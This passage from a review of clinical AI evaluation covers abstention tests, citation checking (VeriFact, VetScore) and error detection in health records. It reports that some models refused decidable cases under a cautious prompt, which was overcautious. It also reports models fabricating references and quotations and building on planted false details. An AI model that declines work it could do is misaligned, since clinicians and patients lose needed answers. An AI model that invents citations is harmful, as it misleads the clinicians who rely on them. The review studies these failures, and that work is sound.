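*CLEAR* kept the patient's details intact and removed the correct option instead. It tested 17 models on three sets of questions, the hardest of which came from clinical cases published in the journal *JAMA*. In the main comparison, each question had three wrong answers and one option for declining to choose among them. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 declined just over 50% of the time when that option was "none of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Choosing at random among the four options would also mean declining 25% of the time, so the model did no better than chance with "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

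This isn't quite a test of whether a model detects missing information, because if the model has identified the diagnosis and it is not listed, "none of the above" is a reasonable answer and "I don't know" would be false. That could explain why the model avoided "I don't know", but not why it chose a wrong diagnosis instead.

The researchers also offered "none of the above" and "I don't know" together, and told the models to choose "I don't know" when they were not certain enough to make a diagnosis. GPT-5.2 chose it in fewer than 1% of cases. Adding the option changed the other answers, but not in a consistent direction. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2's share of wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points when it answered directly and fell by 6 when it reasoned step by step. On the licensing questions, the share fell when it answered directly and rose when it reasoned step by step.

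The models were also less likely to decline to answer when they had more options to choose from. Each additional wrong option lowered GPT-5.2's abstention rate three to four times as much as it lowered the model's accuracy on questions that included the right answer. A long differential diagnosis might have a similar effect, because it contains more candidates that look good enough, but the researchers tested only options they had supplied.

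Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. They removed the correct answer from medical multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain", which they presented as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answers, which left no basis for a choice. The most likely cause is the multiple-choice format, which invites the model to pick an answer. Abstention rates from such tests may therefore be lower than for free-text answers about a real record.

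*CLEAR* attributes the habit to training with human ratings, which rewards answers that seem helpful, but does not test this explanation. The review *When silence is safer* gives a broader explanation, that developers design language models to answer any input.

*CLEAR* also describes the problem as growing with model size, because the gap between accuracy and abstention is wider in larger models. But that gap widens whenever accuracy rises and abstention stays the same, so it doesn't show that larger models decline less often. On the *JAMA* cases with "none of the above", GPT-4o declined about 30% of the time and the newer GPT-5.2 declined more often, while several smaller models fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

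### Gaps that change nothing

Some missing information makes no difference, as in many of the scoring cases in ClinDet-Bench, the February 2026 test by Watanabe and colleagues. Making models decline more often is therefore not always the remedy.

Scoring systems make the distinction between decidable and undecidable cases exact. The lowest possible score, S<sub>min</sub>, assumes that every missing risk factor is absent, and the highest, S<sub>max</sub>, assumes that every one is present. With a threshold T for high risk, there are three outcomes:

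- If S<sub>min</sub> ≥ T, the patient is at high risk whatever the missing items show.
- If S<sub>max</sub> < T, the patient is not at high risk whatever they show.
- If S<sub>min</sub> < T ≤ S<sub>max</sub>, nobody can tell without more information.

The CHADS2 stroke score illustrates all three with a threshold of 2. Risk factors not mentioned in a row of the table are absent in that patient.

| Known risk factor | Missing item | Possible score | Judgement |
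|---|---|---|---|
| Past stroke (2 points) | Blood pressure | 2 or 3 | High risk |
| Heart failure (1 point) | Diabetes | 1 or 2 | Undecidable |
| None | Blood pressure | 0 or 1 | Not high risk |

A model that declines in the first or last row makes a different mistake from one that answers in the middle row. A score that only counted abstentions would reward the model that wrongly declined.

Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scores that it could explain correctly, and with complete information the models were right 93% to 100% of the time. Ignorance of the scores or poor arithmetic therefore does not explain their errors on incomplete cases. The next table shows results for five of the eight models, first with a prompt that asked only for the judgement and then with one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning and urged caution. The second prompt warned the model that a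 mistake would get the user fined and imprisoned.

| Model | Right on decidable cases with a gap | Right on undecidable cases |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 97% → 97% | 34% → 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% → 89% | 32% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 82% → 86% | 57% → 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |

Llama 4 Maverick shows the danger most clearly. With the cautious prompt, it recognised more undecidable cases than any other model but got more than a third of the decidable ones wrong. It was tested on only about twenty cases of each kind, so it lost about four correct answers.

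In Watanabe and colleagues' study, six of the eight models did better on undecidable cases with the cautious prompt than when asked for the judgement alone, without doing worse on decidable ones. These results don't support the study's conclusion that fewer premature judgements inevitably mean more needless abstention. Across all models and prompts, better results on undecidable cases did tend to go with worse results on decidable ones (a rank correlation of −0.45), but this largely reflects differences between models, some of which decline more readily than others. Even with the cautious prompt, the models misjudged between 14% and 57% of the undecidable cases.

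The models' most common error was to fill a gap with a plausible value, typically by treating an unmentioned finding as absent. Clinicians do this too, often sensibly. Few doctors write "no diabetes" in every note, and a patient whose file never mentions diabetes probably does not have it. The evaluation is stricter than ordinary practice in this respect. The assumption is much riskier for a test result, because a missing thyroid level usually means nobody measured it.

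For a scoring system, the model can extract the known risk factors, and ordinary code can calculate the total with and without the missing item's points and compare both with the threshold. The model could still misread an entry, but the code would determine whether the gap matters. Most diagnoses have no points to add up. The nearest equivalent for them would be to have the model write what the clinician should do next if the missing result is normal and if it is abnormal, and flag the gap only if the two differ. The dog prompt requires something similar for contradictory entries, and neither approach has been tested.

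### Asking for the missing item

Yang and Wu let models ask for more information as well as diagnose or defer to a clinician. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients in a public dataset by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of each patient's findings. They tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The model saw the revealed findings and a list of candidate diagnoses, but not how much remained hidden. If it chose to ask, it picked one of the questions still available for that patient, received the true answer from the case file, and then had to diagnose or defer.

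Given the same findings, at least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. With a quarter of the findings, Qwen chose to ask 80% of the time. With three-quarters, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini. Nobody had labelled the right action for each case, so these figures don't show which model chose best. Yang and Wu had also switched off GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning but had not fixed a reasoning setting for the other two.

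The study tested whether Qwen asked useful questions by comparing the result of each question it chose with the result of one drawn at random from the same list. There were 105 such comparisons.

| After one answer | Question chosen by Qwen | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 68% | 57% |
| Gave the right diagnosis | 44% | 38% |
| Selective risk | 35% | 33% |

Qwen appeared to commit to a diagnosis more often when it asked its own questions than when it asked randomly drawn ones, but the diagnoses it committed to did not appear more reliable. The difference in how often it committed was borderline, and the 6-point gain in correct diagnoses could easily be chance (95% interval −3 to 14). In 24 of the comparisons, the random draw picked the same question as Qwen. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times.

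The option to ask did not improve Qwen's results overall either. The figures in the right-hand column below are derived from the differences Yang and Wu report.

| Outcome in 200 cases | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Coverage | 68.5% | 54% |
| Selective risk | 23.4% | 27.8% |

Some diagnoses were lost because Qwen asked for more information when there was none left to give. It did this in half of the cases where it already had all the findings. The list of questions was empty, so the rules recorded those cases as unresolved. In a practice, somebody would reply that no more information was available, and the model could then commit to a diagnosis or defer. Developers who let a model ask questions should allow "not available" as an answer.

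Yang and Wu report a similar result from MediQ, an earlier test from 2024 in which models could question a patient. Prompting the models directly to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Neither experiment measured whether the model's questions help the clinician. A vet who reads "Has the dog had prednisolone since 20 February?" can phone to find out and draw her own conclusion, even if the answer would not have improved the model's.

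### What prompts and training achieve

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helps a good deal in some tests and hardly at all in others. It produced GPT-5.2's large gain on undecidable scoring cases. In *CLEAR*, it raised the average abstention rate by 8.5 percentage points on basic medical questions but only 2.4 on the *JAMA* cases. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, the effect was negligible, and switching on the Qwen models' built-in "thinking" mode made them abstain slightly less often. The paper notes that this agrees with *AbstentionBench* (2025), a general collection of tests that includes MediQ's questions. The subtitle of *AbstentionBench* states that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Reasoning may help more with scoring systems because they give the model a list of items to check, so each step can reveal a missing one. An open diagnostic question has no such list, and more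 reasoning may just produce a better argument for the first guess.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, worked examples did little to improve abstention, even though the researchers had relabelled some of the examples for the altered questions so that abstaining was the right answer. Larger models and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, did not consistently improve abstention either.

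None of these studies trained a model specifically to recognise when a case can be decided. Watanabe and colleagues say that fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, might help. The examples would need to include some incomplete cases that still have a definite answer, such as the patient with a past stroke and no blood pressure reading. If the answer to every incomplete case were "unable to determine", the model might learn to decline whenever anything is missing.

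### The cost of declining

Abstention can harm a patient even when the model has said nothing false. Watanabe and colleagues warn of delayed treatment and unnecessary tests. The patient with atrial fibrillation and a past stroke might wait for a blood pressure reading before anyone discusses a drug to prevent clots, although the reading could not change the risk category. In veterinary practice, the owner usually has to pay for any unnecessary test, which leaves less money for tests that could change the decision. All of these experiments used human cases, so nobody has measured how often a model's abstention would cause these problems in animals.

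Whether to answer depends on how the two kinds of harm compare. Answering is the better choice when

chance of error × harm of a wrong answer < harm of giving no answer

If a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as a delay, the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%. When meningitis is suspected, a delay of a few hours can do great harm, so a much higher chance of error is acceptable for starting treatment. A single confidence threshold will therefore be too high for some patients and too low for others.

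When Qwen could ask or defer, it gave two fewer wrong diagnoses but left 29 more cases undiagnosed. By the same calculation, that is worthwhile only if one wrong diagnosis does more harm than about 15 missing ones. The difference of two wrong diagnoses could also be due to chance.

Abstaining loses less when the model only supports a clinician, because it can withhold a diagnosis and still give other useful information. In the answer about the dog, the model did not settle on a diagnosis but still gave three hypotheses, the findings for and against each, and the question to ask the owner. The benchmarks give no credit for this because they score one chosen option as right, wrong or declined. They measure whether a model would stop before making a decision by itself, which is a different skill from telling a vet what is still missing.

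## Do the model's citations support what it says?

A diagnostic assistant can cite the medical record for facts about the patient and the literature for general medical knowledge. The vet already has the record on her screen, but she has to find a journal article, possibly pay for it, and search it for the relevant sentence before she can check the citation.

For either kind of citation, a reader can check whether the source exists, whether it contains any words the model quotes from it, and whether it supports the claim. For example, entry 3 of the thirsty dog's record exists and contains the enzyme level, but does not by itself support a diagnosis of Cushing's disease.

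### Does the source exist?

General chatbots still get many references wrong. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test built on the guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, 49% of the model's references matched the records in PubMed, an index of medical papers, in every detail. Some of the rest were real papers, because the test counted a small typing error as much as a false title. But the study did not check whether the articles supported the claims, so 49% is an upper limit on how many references were useful.

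*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* distinguishes inaccurate references, which have a wrong name or year but still let a reader identify the article, from hallucinated ones, which match no publication. A hallucinated reference may waste more of a clinician's time because she can't be sure when to stop looking for it.

Citation accuracy also depends on the type of source. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of GPT-5's references to journal articles were fully correct under one test condition, compared with 36% of its references to books.

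Differences between systems are larger still. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis, two reviewers looked up every reference. They verified all 47 from OpenEvidence, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and five of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. They classed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 as fabricated, partly because 34 were general mentions of guidelines without the details a reader would need to find them.

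Retrieval probably explains much of OpenEvidence's result. In the veterinary test by Kartáč and colleagues, software also retrieved the articles, and invented sources were rare.

### Numbered entries in the patient record

Software can easily check that a passage the model cites exists in the patient record. It splits the record into numbered entries or sentences before the model sees it, so it can look up any number the model cites and turn it into a link. It is much harder to ensure that the model cites the right entries.

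ArchEHR-QA is a shared task in which research teams test their systems on the same cases. It measures whether a model's citations to human records support its answers. Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, report that 29 teams submitted 75 systems that year. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) describes how the organisers built the cases. They took questions that patients had posted on health forums about a recent hospital stay, and matched each by hand with an excerpt from a public database of hospital notes. Annotators, including clinicians, marked every sentence of the excerpt as essential, supplementary or not relevant. Clinicians also wrote a 75-word answer that cites particular sentences.

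The 2026 edition of ArchEHR-QA has 167 cases and four subtasks, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). A system must restate the patient's question in at most 15 words, find the smallest set of sentences that supports an answer, write the answer, and match each sentence of a clinician's answer to the sentences that support it. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports only 47 test cases for finding evidence, so scores on that subtask may be imprecise.

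Both citation subtasks use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited sentences that belong in the answer key) with recall (the share of the key that the system cited):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the vet asks whether the dog is taking prednisolone. The answer should cite both of the conflicting entries, 1 and 2. If the model replies "prednisolone dispensed on 20 February (entry 2)", its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.67. The reply matches entry 2 but doesn't tell the vet about the conflict. A checker that only compared the claim with its citation would pass this reply, but measuring recall reveals the omission.

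Many teams chose the evidence before writing the answer. Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues (2025), in *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, had a model classify the sentences several times and kept those it chose often enough. A second step wrote a short answer from those sentences. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numerical settings adjusted in training) selected sentences better than one with 70 billion, so a larger model is not always the safer choice. The weakness of this design is that the answer cannot include a sentence the first step missed.

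*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) tested three open-weight models on an earlier set of 134 cases and found that they had substantial room for improvement. All of these cases are easier in one respect than a diagnostic assistant's work, because the organisers had cut the record down to an excerpt. The cases also test answers to patients' questions, not hypotheses for a clinician.

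### Checking claims one by one

Once the model has cited something, somebody still has to judge whether the record supports the claim. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated this for summaries of hospital stays, using the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. Their system works as follows:

1. The model splits the summary into single claims, such as "the patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease".
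2. It splits the patient's notes into single facts in the same way.
3. For each claim, software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50, with the date and type of the note they came from.
4. The model compares the claim with these facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

"Not supported" covers contradictions and claims that are only partly right. "Not addressed" means that the notes do not mention the matter.

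In one example, a model summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. One of the other three was that doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, they did it for a procedure. A busy reader could easily miss this error because only the reason for the intubation is wrong.

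To test the system, Chung and colleagues collected 13,290 statements about 100 patients, some from summaries written by a model and others from the doctors' original summaries. Three clinicians judged each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, a clinician would need more than an hour to check a 30-claim summary.

For the model's summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% and 84.7%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact therefore does better than the average clinician at this task, but the comparison favours the software. A consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels, so a clinician would probably also agree more often with the consensus than with a colleague. The notes also supported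 most of the claims in these summaries, so a checker could score well even if it rarely marked a claim as unsupported.

Clinicians often disagreed about which claims were unsupported. Among single claims from the model's summaries that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement was only 34%. Agreement is bound to be lower for this group, because it includes only claims that somebody objected to. Even so, all three clinicians agreed on at most about a third of these claims. A developer who wants to warn clinicians about unsupported claims therefore has no firm standard for identifying them.

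VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries, agreeing with the consensus about 79% of the time even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. The doctors had used information missing from the available notes, such as bedside conversations. Chung and colleagues expect a similar fall when a clinician edits a model's draft. If a vet phoned the owner and added "still taking prednisolone" to a draft, a checker of this kind would flag the draft's most reliable statement unless she had already recorded the call.

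Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. One summary listed a chest X-ray, a heart ultrasound and other tests, then said that they showed no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, though that test does not examine the eye. Of the settings the researchers varied, the number of facts retrieved had the largest effect, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts. The researchers have released the labelled statements as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so developers can test newer models on them.

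Results for single claims look very different from results for whole summaries. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries (93%) accurate against the patient records. If each summary had contained 30 independent claims, each with a 93% chance of being right, only about one summary in nine would have been free of errors. So either the system got far more than 93% of its claims right, or the clinicians tolerated small mistakes. They saw room for improvement with rare diseases and with the order of events over long periods.

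### VetScore and veterinary literature

VetScore, which Kartáč and colleagues published in August 2026, applies the same claim-by-claim method to answers about veterinary literature. Software retrieved up to ten articles for each of the 67 questions, and six models wrote 402 answers, averaging about 31 quoted excerpts each. Only three questions concern diagnosis and most ask about treatment or drug safety, so the results apply to a diagnostic assistant mainly when it cites the literature for general medical knowledge.

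| Model | Excerpts word for word on the cited lines | Excerpts faithful after allowing for cuts, formatting and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 99.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 42% | 85.5% |

The right-hand column shows that most mismatches were harmless. GPT-5.4, for example, often shortened a quotation with an ellipsis. But Mistral Small 4 fabricated all or part of more than 14% of its excerpts, compared with under 2% for each of the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models under test, classified the mismatches. Its labels matched the researchers' in 89 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

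An accurate quotation did not always support the claim. The researchers took three passages from nearly every answer and split them into 4,986 claims. They had 18 annotators, six of them vets with at least three years' experience and the rest students or recent graduates. For each claim, three annotators, including at least one of the experienced vets, judged whether the excerpts supported it. They found almost half of the claims unsupported.

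One answer stated that trials had demonstrated the efficacy of diets "enriched with 6.5 per cent MCT oil", a fat used in diets for dogs with epilepsy. The quoted words show how much oil the diets contained, but not whether the diets worked. The article may well report the result a few lines later. The excerpts averaged only 128 characters, and the annotators judged claims against the excerpts and article titles, not the full articles. The finding that almost half of the claims were unsupported therefore means that a vet could not have confirmed them from the quotations, not that they were false.

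### How VetScore weights a claim

The weight of a claim depends on its harm rating, from 1 to 5. A drug dose gets 5 because a wrong one could injure the animal directly, while an explanation of how the drug works gets 2. The rating also depends on the other claims in the passage. "The maximum dose tested was 8 mg/kg" gets 1 by itself but 4 next to "no adverse effects were observed at any dose level", because together they suggest that 8 mg/kg is safe.

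The software raises each rating, *w*, to the power 2.426 and calculates:

score = 1 − (sum of *w*<sup>2.426</sup> for unsupported claims ÷ sum of *w*<sup>2.426</sup> for all claims)

The five ratings become weights of 1, 5.4, 14.4, 28.9 and 49.6, so the highest equals the other four combined. Suppose a passage gives a dose of trilostane with no supporting excerpt (harm 5) and two supported remarks about how the drug works (harm 2 each):

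score = 1 − 49.6 ÷ (49.6 + 5.4 + 5.4) = 0.18

If every claim counted equally, the score would be 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If the excerpts supported the dose but neither remark, the weighted score would be 0.82 and the unweighted score 0.33.

Because the score is a proportion, a dangerous unsupported claim can have little effect on it in a long passage. If the same passage had ten more doses, all supported, it would score 0.91, but the unsupported dose would be just as dangerous. Kartáč and colleagues also define an absolute version, which adds up the weights of the unsupported claims. It is 49.6 for both passages and would be the better basis for a warning.

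The comparison with the experts supports the same conclusion. Kartáč and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the claims in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On whether the excerpts supported a claim, the best checker, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 0.78. On harm, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.76. The small open-weight model Gemma 4 31B reached 0.72 on both, but Nemotron 3 reached only 0.40 on support and 0.53 on harm.

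The researchers then tested whether the harm ratings improved the overall score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, leaving them out of the absolute version lowered its correlation with the experts' weighted scores from 0.74 to 0.67. Leaving them out of the proportional version, calculated over each whole answer, slightly raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.79. The harm ratings therefore help measure how much unsupported risk an answer contains, but there is no sign that they improve the proportional version.

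The experts are also an imperfect standard. Their agreement with each other was 0.62 on support and 0.46 on harm, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The step that splits passages into claims was fairly reliable, with problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor. In one of the 11, a sentence said that old age combined with a brain lesion raises the risk of early death, and the model also extracted the claim that old age alone raises it.

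VetScore and VeriFact examine only what an answer contains, so neither penalises an answer for leaving out a dangerous alternative diagnosis. No one has tested whether VetScore helps vets check answers.

### Do citations make readers less careful?

US rules encourage developers to let professionals review the basis of advice, but two experiments with members of the public suggest that some readers take the presence of a citation as proof and never look at it.

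Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people through the research platform Prolific in March 2024. Each participant asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions instead of relevant ones.

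Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted a chatbot's answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust further. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The relevant citations were not the chatbot's actual sources, because the software had found them by searching the web for the finished answer.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had at least one. This revealed only the web address, so they presumably read the source for even fewer answers. When participants checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.6, about the same as the 7.7 for answers with no citation. Checking may have removed the undeserved trust, or the people who checked may already have been suspicious.

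In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI-generated answers from Google to nine search questions and rated the answers' accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. References raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about vaccines or healthcare, the topics closest to medicine. This is only weak evidence that references don't raise trust in medical answers, because each topic had less data than the whole experiment and the healthcare question was about national policy. References raised trust more among people without a college degree, which is some reason to expect a smaller effect on doctors and vets. People who saw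 references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, so references led to some checking as well as more trust.

Neither experiment measured whether anyone made a worse decision, and neither tested clinicians as a group. There seems to be no comparable figure for how often doctors or vets open a cited source. The German trainees interviewed by Dreher and colleagues mentioned checking a model's sources, but they more often described comparing its answer with guidelines and other established references. Interviews can't show how often they actually did either. Comparing the answer with a guideline may be the better habit, because it can reveal what the answer left out.

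Clinicians may not have time to check a model's claims. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which concerns rare diseases, estimates that verifying them by hand against PubMed takes about 70 minutes. The paper's own system attaches traceable references and cuts this by roughly 50–64%, to 25 to 35 minutes. That is still longer than the 15-minute consultation the paper uses for comparison.

A developer can reduce the work further by showing the record entry or excerpt beside the claim, so the clinician doesn't have to open anything. If software marked only the unsupported claims that could do serious harm, she might read two or three sources instead of thirty. But she could also assume an unmarked claim had been verified when the checker had missed the problem.

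A clinician who reads every source can still be misled, because a citation that matches the record repeats any error in it. If a colleague recorded prednisolone as stopped while the owner kept giving it, "prednisolone stopped in January (entry 1)" would pass every check against the record. VeriFact also treats everything in the notes as true, and Chung and colleagues warn that it may retrieve an old mistake even after a later note has corrected it.

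## Does the model catch contradictions in the record?

A claim can match its cited entry and still be wrong, but something else in the record sometimes exposes the mistake. Contradictions take four main forms:

| Conflict between | Example |
|---|---|
| Two notes | The surgeon's note describes an operation on the left knee, the physiotherapist's on the right |
| A note and structured data | A letter says the patient has stopped warfarin, but the prescription list shows a renewal a week later |
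| A note and medical plausibility | A note gives a cat's weight as 42 kg |
| The record and the clinician's question | A doctor asks for an antibiotic for a patient "with no allergies", whose record contains a severe reaction to penicillin |

Anyone who reads both notes about the knee can see that they conflict. The cat's weight may not contradict anything else in the record, so a checker has to know roughly what cats weigh to notice the problem.

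Sometimes a patient reports the facts accurately but explains them wrongly. In a test case from *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models* (2025), a patient asks for cough medicine and blames a month of dry cough on an old virus. The patient also mentions getting tired on the stairs and a leg that swelled after a long flight. Together, these details suggest a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. The model is expected to point out the conflict between the harmless explanation and the dangerous pattern.

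### How copying spreads an error

Many record systems let clinicians start a note by copying the previous one. Suppose a doctor writes "possible epilepsy" after a young man collapses. A colleague copies the line the next day, and another shortens it to "epilepsy". A neurologist later concludes in a letter that the man had fainted. The record might now contain six notes that mention epilepsy and one letter that rules it out. All six notes repeat one doctor's guess, but a model that treats them as independent evidence will rate epilepsy as the more likely diagnosis.

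Retrieval can make this worse because a retracted diagnosis may still closely resemble the question (*MedBeads*, 2026). Software could treat identical sentences as a single entry with the earliest date, but it would miss the colleague's shortened version.

### Three ways to look for conflicts

The most thorough method splits the record into single claims and compares every claim with every other. *n* claims require *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines hospital notes that contain 77 checkable items on average. One such note needs about 2,900 comparisons, and a record of 30 such notes needs about 2.7 million.

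Developers can reduce the number of comparisons by comparing only claims with similar wording. But *MedBeads* notes that a laboratory result may not resemble the name of the drug whose safety it affects, so a search for similar text could miss a low potassium result in a patient on digoxin. Fixed rules can link some of these pairs. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* gives the rule that pneumonia implies antibiotics. If a summary mentions pneumonia but no antibiotic, and the record shows three days of ceftriaxone, the software flags the summary.

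A second method checks notes against database tables. The model picks out each drug, test result or finding in a note, and software looks for it in the tables. *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced CheckEHR, in which the model writes database queries to search the tables. The team's newer system, EHR-Inspector, gives the model ready-made search tools instead. The tables for a long hospital stay can hold far more readings than fit in a prompt, so the model must choose which to fetch and when to stop. The team tried four models, and the most common error with each was stopping before it had found enough evidence.

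Differences in timing also cause false conflicts. A note may mention a drug the patient took years ago, which is rightly absent from the current prescriptions. EHR-Inspector therefore discards past and planned items before checking for conflicts. Without that step, its precision fell from 72% to 63%.

The third method is a second pass with a separate prompt that tells a model only to look for conflicts. It is simple to add, but the model has to notice two incompatible lines that may be hundreds of pages apart. Length seems to matter even within one note. When Kwon and colleagues had EHR-Inspector process whole notes instead of short segments, its F1 score fell from 75% to 70%. However, splitting a note can separate two statements that contradict each other. For example, "third day after surgery" can't be checked without the date of the operation, so EHR-Inspector first collects the key dates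 from the whole note.

### Finding a planted error in a note

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of error detection in clinical notes. Each of its 3,848 texts is either correct or contains one error in the diagnosis, management, treatment, drug or infectious organism. Most are adapted from medical examination questions, and the other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems in Washington state. Each error inserted into the real notes had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

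The models had to say whether a text contained an error, and about half of the 925 test texts did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 70% of the time and o1-preview 67%. Two doctors, who judged 569 of the texts, were right 80% and 72% of the time. On the texts that were real hospital notes, Claude was right 75% of the time, close to the doctors' 76% and 77%, but o1-preview was right only 58% of the time.

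Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that o1-preview did better on the examination texts because similar material was in its training data. That may be true of o1-preview, but Claude did worse on the examination texts than on the others, scoring 68%.

The two models also made different mistakes. From the published scores, o1-preview flagged 95% of the texts with errors but also about 62% of the correct ones. Claude flagged 63% and 22%. In practice, most notes probably don't contain a serious error, which makes false alarms much more common. If 50 notes in 1,000 had one, these rates would give:

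| In 1,000 notes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 50 | 31 | 48 |
| Correct notes flagged, out of 950 | 207 | 587 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 7.5% |

A clinician would have to read about eight of Claude's flags, or 13 of o1-preview's, to find one real error. The prompt described each text as either correct or containing one error, which may have led to more false alarms.

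Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current products. Developers can test newer models on MEDEC through Medmarks, the collection assembled by Warner and colleagues. *MedErrBench* (2026) argues that MEDEC covers only one language and too few types of error. MedErrBench has 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic, according to *MedGuards* (2026).

Tests can also make detection look easier than it is. *MedFabric* (2026) argues that in some medical datasets people wrote the true statements and language models wrote the false ones, so a detector can tell them apart by style. The paper also treats testing without supplied evidence as the realistic setting. Similarly, a checker working through a long record has to find the entry that exposes the error without being pointed to it.

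### Checking notes against tables

For EHRCon, annotators manually checked 4,101 items from 105 hospital notes against the patients' database entries. Most of the checks are direct, such as whether a white cell count in the note matches the laboratory table. EHR-Inspector reached an F1 score of 86% on this test, 25 points above CheckEHR.

In 2026 the same team published a harder test, EHR-ReasonCon, with 8,042 items from 105 notes. It covers interpretations and trends, such as whether the recorded readings justify a description of the patient's condition. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the grader accepted any clinically plausible match. Recall is the share of all items the system found and classified correctly, whether or not they conflicted with the record's tables.

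| Type of note | Items the tables did not support | CheckEHR, recall | EHR-Inspector, recall | EHR-Inspector, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 42% | 49% | 77% | 72% |
| Physician's note | 16% | 28% | 80% | 72% |
| Nursing note | 17% | 38% | 73% | 72% |

EHR-Inspector is clearly better than its predecessor, but the scores don't show how many conflicts it caught. About 84% of the items in physicians' notes agree with the tables. A program that found every item and labeled them all consistent would catch no conflicts but still have a recall of about 84%, higher than EHR-Inspector's.

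The label "inconsistent" is also broader than "contradictory", because it covers anything the tables do not support, such as an observation that a doctor wrote down but nobody entered in a table. Displaying all such items as contradictions would make the dangerous ones hard to find, so a tool should at least separate statements that conflict with the tables from those that have no matching entry.

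### Building on a false detail

Other experiments test whether a model questions a false detail without being asked to look for one. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known of these in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They gave six models 300 invented cases, each with one made-up detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The models accepted or elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of cases.

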